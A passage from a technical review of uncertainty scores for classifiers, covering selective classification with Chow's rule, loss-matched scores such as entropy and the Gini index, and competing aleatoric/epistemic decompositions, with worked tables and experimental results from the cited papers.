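The proof relies on three assumptions that can each fail in practice: the network's probabilities are the true ones, all errors are equally serious, and every image belongs to one of the network's classes.

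### If the probabilities are wrong

Nobody knows the true class probabilities of a photograph, so practitioners use the softmax output in their place. Borges and colleagues call this the plug-in rule. It makes a wrong decision only when the estimated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the added expected loss for that image is at most the difference between them. For example, if an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.3, the system answers whenever top-1 probability is above 0.7. If the network outputs 0.75 but the true probability is 0.65, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.35, which is 0.05 more than if it had declined.

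When a network's probabilities are wrong, entropy can rank images by risk of error better than top-1 probability does. Suppose a network outputs (0.60, 0.40, 0) for one group of images and is right on 60% of them. For another group it outputs (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) but is right on only 50%. Top-1 probability ranks the second group as safer, while entropy correctly ranks the first as safer, because its entropy is 0.67 nats compared with 0.93 for the second. This would happen regularly if a network were more overconfident when the probability outside its top class is spread over many classes. Theory alone can't show whether real networks behave this way.

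Rabanser and Papernot divide a selective classifier's shortfall from perfect performance into several sources of error. Some accepted images have noisy labels that no classifier could predict. On others, the network predicts a worse class than the best possible classifier would. The score may also rank images badly, so that the classifier accepts the wrong ones, and a finite test set adds sampling error. More accurate class probabilities directly improve the predictions. They also tend to improve the ranking, because top-1 probability moves closer to the chance that the prediction is right.

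### If some errors cost more than others

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of moles into harmless and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A false alarm has a loss of 1, and a missed melanoma has a loss of 9.

| Probability of melanoma | Expected cost of answering "harmless" | Expected cost of answering "melanoma" | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
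| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A doctor with time to check only one of these images should check the second, because even the better answer for it has an expected loss of 0.9. Its top-1 probability is 0.9, which makes it look much safer than the first image. Entropy is equally misleading here, because with two classes it always gives the same ranking as top-1 probability.

Chow's rule still works if expected loss replaces the chance of error. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss is higher than the loss assigned to declining. Franc and colleagues prove this for any table of losses. They call any number that ranks images by expected loss a "proper uncertainty score", and propose two ways to learn one for an existing classifier. One trains a model to predict the classifier's loss on each image, and the other minimises a close approximation of AURC.

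A face recognition system compares a photograph with a gallery of known people and either names one of them or rejects the person as unknown. It can err by accepting a stranger, rejecting a known person, or confusing two known people. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, point out that entropy gives too little weight to the last of these errors. If a photograph could equally well show either of two known people and everyone else is ruled out, the entropy is fairly low, but naming one of them has a 50% chance of being wrong.

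Their alternative adds up the probabilities of the errors that are still possible after the system's decision. For example, a system that has named someone cannot have wrongly rejected a known person. Each kind of error has a weight, tuned on validation data, that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Another term flags rejections that may result from a poor-quality photograph. Across nine benchmarks, this score was best or tied for best at every setting for images and audio, and at most settings for text.

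Researchers usually evaluate medical image segmentation with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. How much a wrong pixel lowers the coefficient therefore depends on the other pixels. For example, finding only 10 pixels of a 20-pixel lesion gives 0.67, while finding 990 pixels of a 1,000-pixel lesion gives 0.99, although both predictions miss 10 pixels. Borges and colleagues derived the best score for deciding which images to pass to a specialist when predictions are evaluated this way. Calculating that score exactly takes too long for images of normal size, so they use a fast approximation and prove that it is close.

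### If the image belongs to an unseen class

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) worked out the best rule for a system that should decline both unfamiliar images and familiar ones that it is likely to misclassify. It declines when

a(1 − p) + b·r > d

Here r is the density of such images among unfamiliar pictures divided by their density among familiar ones. The weights a, b and d reflect how bad it is to misclassify a familiar image, to answer on an unfamiliar one and to decline a familiar one. If b is zero, this is Chow's rule. Otherwise, the system should decline an image with a large enough r even if its top-1 probability is 1.

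Ranking images by top-1 probability alone can reverse their correct order by risk of error. Suppose a network has learned perfectly from images of cats and dogs but now also receives images of foxes. For each image, it outputs the true probabilities of cat and dog, rescaled to sum to one.

| True probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Network's output (cat, dog) |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
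| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | (1, 0) |

The second image is three times as likely as the first to show a fox, yet its top-1 probability is 1. Entropy also ranks the images in the wrong order, with 0 for the second and 0.69 for the first. Both images are equally likely to show a cat, and the network's output for cat is higher for the second only because the rescaling removes a larger probability of fox.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the test images include an unseen class, the best rule declines an image if its top-1 probability is above a threshold, the opposite of Chow's rule. But the threshold differs for each image and depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice, so the result is no reason to distrust confident predictions in general. The proof also assumes no penalty for misclassifying a familiar image, so it covers only the detection of unfamiliar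 images.

In the simplest counterexample, all known classes are equally likely. With nine known classes, top-1 probability is 1/9 and entropy is log 9, whether the chance of an unseen class is 1% or 99%. No threshold on either score can separate the two cases. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

Narasimhan and colleagues implemented their rule by combining top-1 probability with existing unfamiliarity scores. They tested the combinations on an ImageNet classifier, using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They weighted accepting an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as misclassifying a familiar one, and averaged the resulting error over coverages.

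One combination used a "residual" score computed from the network's internal features. It did better than top-1 probability on five of the eight sets of unfamiliar images and worse on the other three. The error measure fell from 0.241 to 0.145 for photographs of celebrities' faces but rose from 0.325 to 0.378 for ImageNet-O. Another combination, based on the overall size of the internal features, did worse than top-1 probability on all eight sets. The better rule requires an estimate of r, and a bad estimate can give worse results than leaving r out. These 2023 tests did not include entropy.

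*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) describes a more basic problem. If a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a pigeon, there is no good way to define the true probabilities of "cat" and "dog", so Chow's rule has no correct value of p to use. Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by including the unseen class in the true probabilities.

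### The loss function behind each score

Top-1 probability is the best score for avoiding errors because Chow's rule counts errors. A different measure of failure leads to a different score. Suppose a classifier outputs the probabilities q and the correct class turns out to be y. Three common loss functions are:

- log loss, −log q_y, which is the usual training loss for classifiers
- zero-one loss, which is 1 if the class with the highest probability is wrong and 0 if it is right
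- squared loss, or Brier loss, which is Σₖ (qₖ − tₖ)², where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others

All three are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities p can't lower the expected loss by reporting anything else. Even that forecaster usually has some loss left, because the label is uncertain. The lowest achievable expected loss is:

| Loss | Lowest expected loss |
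|---|---|
| Log | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, the entropy |
| Zero-one | 1 − maxₖ pₖ, one minus top-1 probability |
| Brier | 1 − Σₖ pₖ², the Gini index |

The log-loss result follows because the expected loss, −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. The divergence measures how far the reported probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and it is zero when they match. The expected Brier loss is 1 − Σₖ pₖ² plus Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)², and the second sum is also zero when q equals p.

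The Gini index is the chance of being wrong when someone guesses a class at random using the true probabilities. It also equals Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the expression that Smith and Gal obtained as an approximation to entropy. It can agree with either of the other scores when they conflict:

| Class probabilities | One minus top-1 probability | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
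| (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.9, the rest spread over 999 classes | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

The Gini index ranks the second image as more doubtful than the first, as entropy does. It ranks the 0.9 image as the safer of the last two, as top-1 probability does. The Gini index squares each probability, so very small ones barely affect it, whereas a thousand of them can together add a lot to entropy.

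Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, use this connection to choose a score. They prove that the score should match the loss used to judge the accepted predictions. The proof uses an average like AURC, which takes the mean loss at each number of accepted predictions and averages those means. With four predictions, the first one accepted counts in all four means, so its loss has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08. The later ones have weights of 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Because the weights fall, the total is lowest when predictions are accepted in order of increasing expected loss.

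Entropy is therefore the right score for a user who judges predictions by log loss, for instance because a later calculation uses all the class probabilities. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, adds that if the network's probabilities are wrong, the best score under log loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the divergence of the network's probabilities from them. The network's own entropy can therefore be misleading even under log loss.

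Hofman and colleagues tested the theory with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted types of forest cover. For each loss, the matching score gave the best ranking, and the choice of score mattered most for zero-one loss. They caution that the matching score's advantage depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect its real expected loss.

### A separate split for each loss

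The same reasoning gives a different split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each loss. Let U be the lowest expected loss for a given set of class probabilities, as in the table above. With several plausible models, the total uncertainty is U of their averaged probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of U over the individual models, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. For log loss, these three quantities are predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information.

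The epistemic part is the expected reduction in loss from finding out which model is right. This table compares the splits for two pairs of models:

| Outputs of the two models | Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | Log | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| | Brier | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.045 |
| | Zero-one | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Log | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
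| | Brier | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| | Zero-one | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

Under zero-one loss, the first pair has no epistemic uncertainty. The models disagree about how likely the first class is, but both would predict it, so finding out which model is right would not prevent any errors. For the second pair, finding out which model is right would reduce the expected error rate from 50% to 10%, so 80% of that pair's uncertainty is epistemic, a larger share than under either of the other losses.

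Ignoring confidence levels can help or hurt, depending on the task. In Hofman and colleagues' active-learning tests on small images, including handwritten digits, choosing examples by zero-one epistemic uncertainty required the fewest labels. Their explanation is that a new label is most useful when the plausible models predict different classes. The same measure was worse than mutual information at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 76%, compared with 86% for mutual information.

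Kotelevskii and Panov independently reached a similar framework. They divide the expected loss on a single image into Bayes risk, which remains even if the model predicts the true probabilities, and excess risk, which comes from the model's errors in estimating them. Bayes risk corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and excess risk to epistemic uncertainty. Both depend on the unknown true probabilities, so a practical measure has to use the plausible models in their place.

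There are several ways to do this, so one loss can produce several epistemic measures. For log loss, the average divergence from each model to the averaged prediction is mutual information, which is 0.063 for the first pair in the table. Measuring the divergence in the other direction gives 0.071, and averaging the divergence between models over all pairings, including each model with itself, gives 0.134. In Kotelevskii and Panov's experiments, none of these options was clearly best.

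They also compared total uncertainty and its two parts as scores for detecting errors, using ensembles of 20 networks and averaging over several losses. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 86.8% for total uncertainty, 86.5% for the aleatoric part and 82.9% for the epistemic part. After they shuffled some of the labels, the epistemic part fell to 72.3%, while the other two stayed above 82%. This fits the theory, since noisy labels cause errors on which plausible models can agree. Hofman and colleagues likewise argue that a classifier should use total uncertainty to decide when to decline to answer, because an error is equally bad whatever caused it.

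*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) further divides aleatoric uncertainty into specification uncertainty, which a more complete input would remove, and residual aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. Suppose a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and a sharper scan would make one of them 99% certain. Under zero-one loss, the chance of error would fall from 0.5 to 0.01, so specification uncertainty would be 0.49 and residual aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.01. Under log loss, they would be 0.637 and 0.056 nats.

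Estimating specification uncertainty requires plausible versions of the complete input, which a classifier's output does not provide. In one test on questions with missing context, a language model generated clarifications of each question. Specification uncertainty separated the incomplete questions from the complete ones with an AUROC of 78%, while the residual aleatoric and epistemic parts reached only 54% and 52%.

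## Objections to the entropy split, and proposed replacements

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but argue that expected entropy and mutual information are poor measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their examples use a yes-or-no question about one image, such as whether it shows a bird. "Yes" has some true probability, and a set of plausible models represents a belief about that probability. Someone who knows nothing might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone else might be sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, without knowing which.

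The table gives the split in bits for these two beliefs and for two narrower ones.

| Belief about the probability of "yes" | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |

Wimmer and colleagues think the belief in the first row should have more epistemic uncertainty than the one in the second. The first represents complete ignorance, yet most of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric, while the second has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty even though it rules out every value except two. They also object that the two beliefs have the same total uncertainty, which happens because predictive entropy depends only on the average probability, 0.5 in both cases.

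### The required properties

Behind these objections is a list of properties that Wimmer and colleagues require of any set of measures:

- No uncertainty is negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief allows only one value.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when all values are equally likely.
- Spreading a belief out without changing its average never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In a strict version, both must rise.
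- Shifting a belief towards equal class probabilities, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. This also has a strict version.
- Shifting a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information fails the third requirement in the first two rows and the last requirement in the other two. The difference between 0.039 and 0.043 is small, and Wimmer and colleagues overstate it by printing 0.08 for the second value. Other examples give a larger gap. Two models that output 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while two that output 0 and 0.2 have 0.108 bits. Whether this is a flaw is debatable, because a single "yes" would rule out the model that output 0 but would barely help to choose between 0.4 and 0.6.

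Wimmer and colleagues also mistakenly state that mutual information violates the spreading requirement. The requirement applies when the average stays fixed, but their example goes from a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief, which changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5. With a fixed average, predictive entropy stays the same and spreading the belief lowers expected entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information rises. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which Wimmer co-wrote, proves the strict version of the requirement for a measure that equals twice the mutual information when there are two classes.

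The list also contradicts itself. Moving each value p in the uniform belief to 1 with probability p, and to 0 otherwise, spreads the belief without changing its average and produces the belief split between 0 and 1. The strict spreading requirement therefore gives the split belief more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, which the third requirement forbids. Under the weaker version, the two beliefs must have equal epistemic uncertainty. Both versions conflict with the intuition behind the main counterexample, that the split belief should have less epistemic uncertainty.

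### Whether the parts should add up

A second objection concerns the sum. Expected entropy is an average over plausible models, so it depends on how much learning remains. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and an observer starts with the uniform belief and updates it after each toss.

| Tosses seen, all heads | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
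| 9 | 0.439 | 0.384 | 0.055 |
| 99 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.006 |

This coin has no randomness, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is always zero. Yet about 70% of the uncertainty that the 99 tosses removed had been counted as aleatoric. For a fair coin, expected entropy would also start at 0.721 but end near 1. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and Wimmer and colleagues note that the observer cannot tell which.

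They argue that even ideal measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could not sum to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both maxima are 1 bit, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin, whose aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. One way to keep the sum is to let the parts have different maxima.

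Sale and colleagues defend adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total by defining both through a loss, much as in the splits for log, Brier and zero-one loss. Epistemic uncertainty is then how much knowing the true probability would reduce the expected loss, and the two parts add up to the total by definition.

The counterexample also looks less strange under this definition. For the split belief, the revealed probability is 0 or 1, so the expected log loss falls from 1 bit to 0. For the uniform belief, it falls only to 0.72 bits, because the revealed probability may be a value such as 0.4 or 0.6, which leaves the outcome uncertain. The 0.72 is the right average over coins with every possible bias, although it is wrong for most individual coins. Wimmer and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to measure how little someone knows, while the loss definition measures how much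 their expected log loss would fall if they learned the true probability.

### Definitions that conflict

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and applies some of them to the belief split between 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, and close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on where the image lies. *Position* attributes the near-minimum reading to Wimmer and colleagues' list, but the spreading requirement rules that reading out. The reading follows only from the informal argument that fewer possibilities mean more knowledge.

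"Aleatoric" is ambiguous too. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that no amount of data will remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because that kind of model cannot reduce them. Others disagree because a more flexible model would remove them. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms as a rough guide to what a method is for, provided that authors define them each time. They also cite an older view from engineering, that modellers use the labels only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly describe the split as a modelling convention.

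*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the confusion to the use of two words for many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for quantities that can all differ: the entropy that would remain after unlimited training, the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, and the expected entropy of the current models. The paper instead defines reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty after more training, for a stated loss, learning method and source of new data.

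The effect of more data depends on whether it comes from the same source or a new one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a proof that relies on this difference. Suppose every training photograph comes from site A, where the labels are coin flips. At site B, a hidden switch sets every label to "yes" or every label to "no". Photographs from A contain no information about the switch, so the mutual information for a photograph from B stays at 1 bit no matter how many photographs from A are in the training set. One labelled photograph from B reduces it to zero.

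Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot always be both the mutual information and the uncertainty that more of the same training data would remove. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. If a classifier's training set has only horses, cows and zebras, its uncertainty about an okapi belongs in the third category. The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training photograph in a thousand comes from B, mutual information falls only after roughly a thousand photographs.

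An ensemble can miss this uncertainty. If every network has learned from many problems of this kind to output 0.5 for a photograph from B, their outputs are identical. The usual calculation then gives zero mutual information, although the true value is 1 bit.

### Mutual information as a guide to new labels

Houlsby and colleagues proposed mutual information as a way to choose training examples on which models disagree. If it measures reducible uncertainty badly, something else must explain why it works well for choosing examples.

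Bickford Smith and colleagues compared mutual information with the fall in predictive entropy after unlimited data and with the expected fall in parameter uncertainty after one more observation. They used simple models for which they could calculate the answers exactly. Mutual information was a closer estimate of the fall in parameter uncertainty, which suits active learning, where only a few labels are added at a time. In separate active-learning experiments, choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by predictive entropy, although predictive entropy tended to be the better estimate of its own long-run fall.

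### Measuring each class separately

Sale and colleagues' replacement treats a classification as a series of yes-or-no questions, one per class, and computes uncertainty for each. A doctor can then see whether the uncertainty is about a dangerous diagnosis or a harmless one. In one of their examples, a cancer patient's scan had low uncertainty for melanoma but high uncertainty for lung cancer and lymphoma, which suggested labelling more scans of the latter two.

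The proposed replacement applies the variance split described earlier to each class, so the epistemic part is the variance of the class probability between models. Adding up the classes gives totals for the whole image. This split meets the shifting requirement, which the entropy split does not, because models that output 0.4 and 0.6 for a class have the same variance, 0.01, as models that output 0 and 0.2.

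Using variance does not fix the main counterexample. The variance is 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the split one, so the split belief has three times as much epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier describes another measure, which is how far probability must move to turn a belief into one with no epistemic uncertainty. Moving all the probability to 0.5 takes an average distance of 0.25 from the uniform belief and 0.5 from the split one, so the split belief again has more epistemic uncertainty.

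The new measures' better theoretical properties made little practical difference in Sale and colleagues' tests. With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, rejecting the most uncertain images raised accuracy about as much with the new measures as with entropy. In four tests of detecting unfamiliar images, the AUROCs of the epistemic measures were within two percentage points of each other.

Variance has its own weakness, which Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, set out to correct. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, however much the models disagree. Toure and Stephens divide the variance by twice the average probability:

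Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average probability of class k. The formula comes from approximating entropy by a quadratic function around the average prediction. The curvature of entropy in the direction of class k is −1/μₖ, so the same variance contributes more when μₖ is small. The contributions sum to approximately the mutual information.

Suppose two networks classify a skin photograph. The last two columns are in nats.

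| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 | Variance | Cₖ | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| Wart | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Melanoma | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.0139 |

Melanoma has the lowest variance but accounts for most of the mutual information. One network assigns it a probability of zero and the other assigns it 4%.

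Class k's exact contribution to mutual information is the average of pₖ log(pₖ/μₖ) over the networks. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation Cₖ because the exact value must approach zero as a class becomes rarer, while Cₖ can remain large. But when it does, it may no longer approximate mutual information. If one network in a hundred gives melanoma a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, Cₖ is 0.495 and the exact contribution is 0.046. Their check, which compares the next term of the approximation with Cₖ, would flag this case as unreliable.

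Toure and Stephens deliberately let their per-class contributions violate the shifting requirement, because a measure that ignores the average probability can't correct for a class being rare. They also count meeting the spreading requirement as an advantage over mutual information, but that depends on Wimmer and colleagues' mistaken claim.

They tested the method on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from a pool of 39,970. The system passed the images it was least certain about to a specialist, and they measured risk as how often it classified serious disease as safe among the images it kept. Using the contributions of the serious grades lowered this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Part of the gain over mutual information is expected, because the test counts only errors on serious grades, while mutual information covers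 all grades.

### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, keep entropy but argue that the usual split hides two choices. If p is the list of probabilities from the model that makes the prediction and q is the list of true probabilities, they define total uncertainty as

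H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the entropy of the prediction, which they call aleatoric. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth, which they call epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty here is a property of the predicting model, not of the data.

Nobody knows q, so each measure replaces it with one other model, the average of the plausible models, or each plausible model in turn. The prediction can come from one chosen network, the average, or a network picked at random each time. Three options for each choice give nine measures. The table shows six of them, in nats, for two networks that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4).

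| Predicting model | Stand-in for the truth | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | Average | 0.398 | 0.325 | 0.072 |
| First network | Each network in turn | 0.438 | 0.325 | 0.113 |
| Average | Average | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Average | Each network in turn | 0.633 | 0.562 | 0.071 |
| Random network | Average | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| Random network | Each network in turn | 0.633 | 0.499 | 0.134 |

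The fifth row is the usual entropy split. It describes a system that picks one network at random for each image, but most ensembles predict with the average of their networks' predictions. The third row uses that average both as the prediction and in place of the true distribution, so all of the predictive entropy counts as aleatoric.

The last row is the measure from *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. It avoids the assumption that the averaged prediction is the true one, and its epistemic part is never lower than mutual information. However, it becomes infinite if one model gives a class zero probability and another doesn't. The belief split between 0 and 1 therefore has infinite epistemic uncertainty, while the uniform belief has 0.72 bits. This widens the gap that Wimmer and colleagues objected to.

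Schweighofer and colleagues tested the measures with ensembles of ten networks on four small-image datasets. In one test, the system rejected its most uncertain predictions. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%.

| Score | One network predicts | Average predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The one network's own entropy | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Predictive entropy | 88.12 | 90.23 |
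| Expected entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Total, one network against each in turn | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Total, average against each in turn | 88.22 | 90.30 |

In each column, the best score is the one whose predicting model matches the system's. When the ensemble average made the predictions, that score led predictive entropy by only 0.07 points, and results typically varied by about 0.05 points between runs. Using the other networks made a larger difference when a single network made the predictions, as scoring them against the whole ensemble added 0.74 points over that network's own entropy.

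No measure was best at every task. Total uncertainty was best on average at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and an epistemic measure was best on only one of 16 dataset pairs. The epistemic measures were better at detecting corrupted versions of familiar photographs when the corruption was moderate, but not when it was most severe.

The active-learning results weaken the case for mutual information even in its original use. On handwritten digits, it did about as well as predictive entropy, and random selection beat every measure until the training set had about 100 images. On pictures of clothing, mutual information did worse than both predictive entropy and expected entropy.

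## Experiments that vary the training data, the noise and the model

If the two estimates measure what their names suggest, adding training data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one, and adding noise should raise the aleatoric estimate without changing the epistemic one. Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a photograph, so researchers usually test this prediction by varying the amount of data or noise and checking which estimate changes.

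### Kendall and Gal's tests

In 2017, Kendall and Gal trained a depth network and a segmentation network, each on a quarter, half or all of its training set. The depth network used Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test photographs of outdoor scenes with depths from a laser scanner. The segmentation network used CamVid, which has 367 training and 233 test images of road scenes labelled with 11 classes. Kendall and Gal also ran the networks on NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs, to see how the uncertainty estimates respond to unfamiliar images.

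The table gives averages over all test pixels. For depth, both estimates are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric estimate is an entropy and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the logits, reported in thousandths.

| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, a quarter | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
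| Make3D, all | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Make3D, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| CamVid, a quarter | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, half | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| CamVid, all | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| CamVid, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| CamVid, all | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results on familiar images fit the prediction well. Quadrupling the training data cut the epistemic variance by 64%, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. The segmentation results fit less well. The epistemic estimate fell by 31%, but the aleatoric estimate rose by about half before falling back. Kendall and Gal give no figures for repeated runs, so that rise may be due to chance.

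A steady aleatoric estimate can still be wrong. Trained on all the Make3D data, the depth network had a root-mean-square error of 3.87 metres, or a mean squared error of about 15 square metres. If the variances in the table are in square metres, the aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to only 3.3.

On images unlike the training data, Kendall and Gal's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell slightly for depth, from 0.485 to 0.461, but more than doubled for segmentation, from 0.111 to 0.264. The segmentation result contradicts their other conclusion, that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such images. The epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, so it was still the better warning of an unfamiliar image. But a user who took the aleatoric estimate literally would have concluded that the rooms were inherently ambiguous, when in fact the network had not been trained on any images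 of rooms.

Extra outdoor training data also affected the two networks' epistemic estimates for rooms differently. The segmentation network's estimate rose slightly, as one would expect if only indoor photographs could reduce it. The depth network's estimate fell from 15.0 to 4.87, below the 7.73 it had on familiar images when trained on a quarter of the data. A threshold for "unfamiliar" chosen for the depth network at one training-set size would therefore fail at the other.

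The gains in accuracy were small. Segmentation is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. On CamVid it was 67.1% for the plain network, 67.4% with the aleatoric part, 67.2% with the epistemic part and 67.5% with both. Kendall and Gal's implementation of the plain network had beaten the published one by 0.2 points, so the 0.4-point gain from adding both parts is not much larger than the difference between two implementations of the same design. On Make3D, adding both parts reduced the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but increased the root-mean-square error from 3.92 to 4.08.

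Kendall and Gal found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at flagging errors. They removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and measured precision on the rest. A network with only the aleatoric estimate and one with only the epistemic estimate produced nearly the same curve. They suggest that when a network has only one of the estimates, that estimate tends to compensate for the missing one. If so, an aleatoric estimate from a single network already includes some epistemic uncertainty.

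### Aleatoric estimates that move with the amount of data

Wimmer and colleagues varied the training data for image classifiers and used the entropy split to measure the classifiers' uncertainty. They compared ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network, fits a normal distribution around its weights and draws plausible models from it. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, scaled so that the highest possible entropy is 1.

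| Share of training data | Ensemble, aleatoric | Ensemble, epistemic | Laplace, aleatoric | Laplace, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 | 0.636 | 0.214 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 | 0.435 | 0.168 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.028 |

The ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell by 93%, although the test photographs stayed the same. With the smallest training set, 1% of the data, three quarters of the total uncertainty counted as aleatoric. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate also fell on MNIST's handwritten digits, though it was low from the start. The Laplace approximation came closest to the prediction on MNIST, where its epistemic estimate dropped from 0.766 to 0.072 and its aleatoric estimate never exceeded 0.07.

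De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the opposite error. They trained networks on 1% to 100% of each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings. They used four methods to obtain plausible models, including dropout and deep ensembles. With the entropy split, the aleatoric estimate tended to rise with the amount of data in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method.

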